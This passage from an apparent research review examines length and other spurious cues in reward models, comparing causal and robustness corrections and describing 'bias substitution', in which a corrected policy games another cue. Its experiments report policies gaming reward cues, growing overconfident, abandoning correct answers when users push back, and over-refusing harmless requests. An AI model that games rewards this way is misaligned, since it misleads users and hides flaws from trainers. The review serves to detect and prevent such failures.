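| Responses from other prompts added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation in two datasets, though on WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance. It worked well on the technical answers, where the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for the policy trained on the original reward, and won 57% of comparisons against that policy. On the dialogues, the correlation hardly changed.

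To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how much higher the reward model scored the chosen response than the rejected one during training. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero. Large differences mostly followed length. The chosen response was usually the longer one in pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong. They suggest that reward models may rely too much on a small set of easy examples.

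A causal graph doesn't predict this pattern. It can show that length and quality both predict the label, but not which one a network will learn sooner or how heavily it will use each. DynaCF, a reweighting method, worked only when it recalculated its weights during training, which also suggests that the course of learning matters.

The evidence that easy examples are the main cause is weaker. When Singhal and colleagues trained only on low-confidence examples, about half of the data, the correlation with length fell substantially for the technical answers but stayed at 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on the dialogues. If a few easy examples were the main cause, removing them should have lowered the correlation more. The dialogue result may also have a statistical explanation, since balancing stops length from predicting the label by itself, but length may still help predict it in combination with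 other features.

### Direct comparisons and shared algorithms

Few experiments compare the two approaches directly. In one of the best, Yang and colleagues trained policies on math problems with their CausalRM and two methods that make no causal claims. GoalRM learns by contrasting good responses with bad ones, and InfoRM uses a single information bottleneck. Before this training, the policy's accuracy was 66.9% on familiar kinds of problem and 80.0% on new kinds.

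| Reward model | Accuracy on preference pairs | Policy, familiar problems | Policy, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

CausalRM did best, but GoalRM achieved about three quarters of CausalRM's gain over the ordinary reward model on familiar problems and more than four fifths on new ones. The order was different on the dialogue data with the planted phrase, where GoalRM scored only 62.2%, below InfoRM's 66.8%. The main comparison includes no ensemble or group DRO, so it doesn't show whether CausalRM would beat the standard robustness methods.

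The two approaches also often arrive at the same procedure, which further blurs the distinction between them. CausalRM extends InfoRM. Ye and colleagues present PRISM as a remedy for shortcuts, but its penalty on the correlation between reward and cue is a weaker form of the marginal penalty that Veitch and colleagues derived from a causal graph. Singhal and colleagues obtained the last row in the table of their results by pairing a prompt's own response with one from another prompt. They had simply noticed that this made reward models more robust. Liu and colleagues later built RRM on the same idea and justified it with a causal graph.

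Reweighting can reproduce backdoor adjustment exactly if each answer is given the weight P(length) / P(length | writer). In the earlier example, long answers made up 80% of the strong model's 500 and 20% of the weak model's 500. Each long answer by the strong model therefore counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 answers, and each long answer by the weak model as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Both models contribute 250 to the weighted total, so the approval rate for long answers is the average of 80% and 40%, or 60%, the same as the backdoor formula gave.

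Balancing by length and label uses the same kind of weighted loss but with different weights. It equalizes the approval rates of long and short answers, which also removes any difference due to annotators' taste or to useful information. In both cases the algorithm comes from the robustness literature, and the causal question is which variables should determine the weights.

Recent methods combine the two more closely. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues estimate how much training on each possible tie would change the model. This is a standard technique for tracing a model's behavior to its training data, but they use a counterfactual measure for the quantity they want to reduce. In a simulation, they keep the features that determine a response's quality, replace its spurious features with those of another response, and measure how much the reward changes. Patterning is similar.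 It requires no causal graph or list of cues, but its targets come from RM-Bench, whose makers used a language model to rewrite each response in plainer styles while trying to preserve the content. The method depends on these counterfactual pairs to distinguish style from substance.

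## Testing the corrected reward model under optimization

Many of the tests so far use a fixed set of prompts and responses. A corrected reward model can pass such a test and still train a worse policy, because training moves the policy toward responses that the set may not contain. Suppose one response in 10,000 from the starting model makes a certain kind of overconfident claim, and the reward model scores these responses 1 point higher than the rest. With β at 0.1, training multiplies their odds by e^10, about 22,000, so they make up 69% of the trained policy's responses. A sample of 1,000 responses from the starting model has less than a 10% chance of containing one.

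When developers correct a reward model for a single cue, such as length, the policy may earn reward through another, such as sounding more confident. *Reward Bias Substitution* calls this bias substitution and argues that the usual tests can't detect it.

### What can happen when developers remove one cue

The paper's definitions start from a list of features, such as length, stated confidence and flattery. A reward model's linear reliance on these features is the set of coefficients from a linear regression of its scores on them, using the audit data. If Φ is the list of features and R̃ the score, the coefficients are

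g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦR̃].

A single-axis mitigation is any change to the reward model that brings one chosen coefficient closer to zero. The simplest version subtracts the estimated contribution of the cue:

corrected reward = reward − g_length × length.

On the audit data, the corrected reward has a length coefficient of exactly zero, and the other coefficients don't change. The length coefficient would be zero even if the correction did harm, so checking it on the same data doesn't test the correction.

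The researchers classify the result by comparing two policies trained with the same β, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The classification depends on how true quality changes and whether any unwanted cue other than the targeted one changes.

| True quality | Other unwanted cues stay the same | Another unwanted cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
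| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution, neutral |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution, harmful |

A correction that reduces padding but slightly increases flattery can easily look like a complete success. If the reduced padding helps users more than the added flattery hurts them, the win rate goes up and nobody has a reason to look for the flattery.

Oddly, "changes" includes decreases. If shorter responses were also less flattering, most developers would be pleased, but the result would count as contaminated under the definition or, if quality fell, as a substitution. Reserving the term for cases where the other cue moves in the unwanted direction seems more sensible.

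### Four outcomes with identical audit scores

The paper proves that no score computed from the audit data can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even when the true quality of every response in that data is known. Such scores include accuracy on preference pairs, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of these.

The proof is an example, which this version simplifies by using round numbers and reversing the sign of one correlation so that the second cue increases. Suppose a reward model's score is length + confidence + quality, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and developers want only quality. The three are unrelated in the audit data, so the regression gives each a coefficient of 1, and the correction subtracts length, leaving confidence + quality.

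Four developers use these two rewards to train four starting models, with β at 1. The starting models differ in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their responses. If the features are normally distributed, rewarding one with a weight of 1 raises its average by 1 and changes the average of any other feature by its correlation with the rewarded one. Removing the reward for length undoes both effects.

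| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Average length falls by 1 in every row. The four developers also share the same audit data and rewards, so each audit score is the same for all four. In the substitution row, the starting model's longer responses tend to be better and less confident, so rewarding length had raised quality and lowered confidence. Removing that reward raises average confidence from 0.5 to 1 and lowers average quality from 1.5 to 1.

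The four cases differ only in the starting model, and the audit data contain nothing from it, so the theorem is not very surprising. As the researchers acknowledge, a developer can do better by drawing the audit data from the starting model and weighting each response by e^(reward/β) to imitate the trained policy. But the estimate is unreliable when the trained policy mostly writes responses that the starting model rarely writes, such as the one-in-10,000 response above.

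Audit scores are an informative but far from decisive guide to how a reward model performs under optimization. Wen and others trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, then compared each model's accuracy on RewardBench with how well the resulting policies did. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

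A matching theorem states that measurements on the two trained policies are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the changes in quality and in the other cues define the outcomes. The theorem is useful mainly because it specifies what to measure. Developers still have to find a measure of true quality and list the cues a policy might exploit, and the researchers accept that such a test can only rule out substitution among the listed cues. The test also relies on averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident on half of its answers and less confident on the other half.

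The choice of audit data can change the correction as well as the test. Reward is often nonlinear in length, so its slope depends on how long the audit responses are. In one of the paper's simulations, shifting their average length by 1.5 standard deviations changed the estimated reliance on length from 1.0 to −1.4. Correcting with the first estimate lowered true quality, while correcting with the second added a reward for length and raised true quality.

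### The size of the rewards

Audit scores that depend only on rankings also don't detect changes in reward scale. If a correction halves every reward, rankings and accuracy stay the same, but the effect on the policy is the same as doubling β, so the policy moves less.

Subtracting a cue usually changes the spread of the rewards, and can increase it. Suppose the score is 0.5 × length + confidence + quality, and length correlates at −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality. Removing the length term raises the standard deviation of the rewards from 1.12 to 1.41, because length had been partly offsetting the other two terms.

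Scale can also make a perfect correction look harmful. Suppose the original score is length + quality, and the two have a correlation of 0.5 in the starting model's responses. The correction leaves only quality in the score, which is what the developers want. With β at 1, average quality falls from 1.5 to 1, because the reward for length had also been raising quality. By the paper's definition, this is overcorrection. However, the uncorrected policy had moved further from the starting model, as measured by the KL divergence. If the developers lower β to 0.58, the corrected policy moves equally far and its average quality reaches 1.73. So it makes sense to compare the two policies at equal KL divergence as well as at equal β.

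### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The paper's main experiment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that penalized verbose answers in the math test of *One Bias After Another*. In GRPO, the language model generates several responses to each prompt, four in this case, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

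The researchers subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward, and trained four policies at each setting with different random seeds. They tested the policies on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and on TriviaQA, which consists of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words. On TriviaQA, each policy also stated the probability that its answer was right.

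| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

A developer who looked only at length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Only the penalty differed systematically between the settings, so the experiment is good evidence that it caused the other changes too. At 8 points, the changes in confidence and TriviaQA accuracy are statistically significant, though the 95% interval for accuracy is wide (0.29 to 0.52). At 4 points, the evidence is borderline.

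The evidence that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model favored confident answers among the policy's responses. They infer, plausibly, that it did from earlier findings that reward models penalize hedging. Hedging also takes up tokens, so a length penalty further discourages it. They suggest checking the inference by comparing responses to the same prompt and estimating how reward varies with confidence at a given length. They also didn't count refusals, which would lower accuracy for a different reason.

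The penalty also overcorrected for length. Without it, the trained policies wrote only 12 tokens more than the starting model, and with the largest penalty they wrote 22 fewer. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when developers push hard for brevity. An accurate correction might have been much smaller and done less damage.

The paper cites some outside evidence for a similar pattern. Miao and others applied a length penalty to three other language models, using a different reward model. The policies' win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals, which the penalty didn't target. But they showed the refusals through examples and didn't compare their frequency with that of an unpenalized policy, so it isn't clear that the penalty made refusals more common.

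Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO experiment. When a user challenged a correct answer, the policies abandoned it 58% of the time with no penalty, 65% with a 4-point penalty and 60% with an 8-point penalty. The starting model already did so 65% of the time, which left limited room for an increase.

### Retesting two published corrections

The researchers also retested two corrections for length with best-of-N selection: Huang and colleagues' regression, which subtracts the average reward for responses of similar length, and the activation edit from *One Bias After Another*, which removes a direction for verbosity. A small language model generated 64 responses to each prompt, and the researchers selected the response that each of five reward models scored highest before and after each correction.

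The regression succeeded by its own standard, lowering the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across pooled responses to AlpacaEval prompts. But best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

For example, suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 2, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words that both score 4. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt. But a linear regression on all four answers gives a slope of 0.8 points per 100 words, because the second prompt has longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting this length effect from the scores makes the pooled correlation zero, but the longer answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 lower than the shorter one.

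The table gives the correlation between reward and length within AlpacaEval prompts. The length-adjusted win rates compare the responses chosen after each correction with those chosen before it, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, regression | Correlation, activation edit | Win rate, regression | Win rate, activation edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
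| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The regression turned a preference for longer responses into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. On grade-school math problems, it instead left all five reward models favoring longer answers. For the AllenAI model, the accuracy of the chosen answers also fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

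Even the correlation within prompts doesn't predict the win rate well. The activation edit brought the AllenAI model's correlation almost to zero, yet its win rate was the lowest in the table. After the regression, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest correlation of all, and its win rate was slightly above 50%. This supports the paper's argument that developers need to look at the responses a corrected reward model selects.

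The differences from the regression are small, ranging from 1.8 points below parity to 1.2 above. The researchers used the same standard regression setting for every reward model, so tuning might have helped. Because they didn't measure confidence, flattery or other cues in the chosen responses, the losses could be due to either overcorrection or substitution. Three of the paper's five authors helped develop the activation edit, so its better results need an independent check.

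### Are length and sycophancy linked?

A length correction can affect flattery only if length and flattery tend to go together, or if shorter responses leave room for something else that tends to go with flattery. The researchers looked for a link between length and flattery in an existing dataset of posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts where Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault.

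Responses that a language-model judge said endorsed the poster's actions were on average 124.5 characters shorter than other responses (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjusting for differences between models and between posts. A length penalty would therefore tend to favor endorsement. But when the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, siding with the poster was not reliably associated with the length of their responses.

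This is observational evidence from one kind of question, and the link may be reversed elsewhere. The paper cites work by Beigi and others in which policies trained to exploit verbosity also became more sycophantic, and vice versa. In that setting, penalizing length might reduce flattery. Developers have to measure the direction of the link for their own policy and prompts.

### What published tests leave out

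The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference-trained models and concluded that none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-N retest. Twelve others reported better policies but did not track a stated list of other unwanted cues. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

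The group of twelve includes several causal methods, among them Liu and colleagues' borrowed responses, Wang and colleagues' distribution penalty and Song and colleagues' backdoor adjustment. The better policies these methods produced are evidence in their favor. The published results can't rule out bias substitution, though the missing measurements don't imply that it occurred.

Common leaderboards don't fill this gap. RewardBench and RM-Bench test reward models on fixed responses, so the impossibility theorem applies to them. AlpacaEval and Arena evaluate text generated by policies, but they don't report how much flattery or confidence changed after a correction.

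### Would a causal correction avoid substitution?

The researchers also describe the problem in causal terms. Most published corrections remove an association, such as a regression coefficient. A causal correction would instead use the controlled direct effect of the cue on true quality. The researchers argue that preference data rarely identify this effect, because identifying it requires either an experiment or strong assumptions about unmeasured common causes.

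Rewriting experiments can estimate how a response's length affects the reward model's score, but preference labels can't show how length affects true quality.

Knowing both effects would help avoid overcorrection, such as penalizing good long answers in the earlier example of the strong and weak models.

It would not prevent substitution, though, as the example with four starting models shows. There, length adds exactly 1 point to the score when confidence and quality are fixed, and adds nothing to true quality. The regression coefficient therefore equals the controlled direct effect on the score, and subtracting it is the right correction for length. One of the four policies still becomes more confident and worse, because the score still rewards confidence. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that these failures come from the gap between association and causation.

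A causal correction would avoid substitution only if it covered every unwanted cue that the policy could exploit. Kim and colleagues used counterfactual pairs, which come closer to isolating a direct effect than a regression does, but they didn't measure how confident or flattering their policy's responses were. Methods that train the reward model to recognize quality, such as Crome, have a better chance of covering cues nobody listed. But responses selected with Crome refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those selected with an ordinary reward model. This difference is small and, without reported uncertainty, may be noise.

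### A checklist for testing a correction

Most of these steps come from the paper's recommendations. The comparison at equal KL divergence follows from the example of the perfect correction.

1. Run the original and the corrected reward models under optimization, on the same prompts. Best-of-N selection is the cheapest way to start, because both reward models can choose from the same responses. A short training run is a stronger test, since it can find responses that the starting model rarely writes.
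2. Use at least two starting models from different families. The same correction can help one and harm the other.
3. Measure the cues that the correction didn't target. The minimum is length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and it is worth adding formatting and refusals. Decide in advance how large a change matters, because with 20 independent cues and a 5% error rate for each, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.
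4. Measure true quality with something other than the reward model, such as questions with known answers or judgments from people who didn't label the training data. Include more than one kind of task, since MMLU alone would have missed the fall in TriviaQA accuracy.
5. Report the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction, along with how far each policy moved from its starting model. Compare the policies at equal KL divergence as well as at equal β.
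6. If quality falls, repeat the test with a fraction of the correction. If a partial correction improves quality, the full one went too far. If none does, length may have carried useful information, but this isn't certain. In the overcorrection row of the earlier example, length is worthless and every partial correction still lowers quality when β stays the same.
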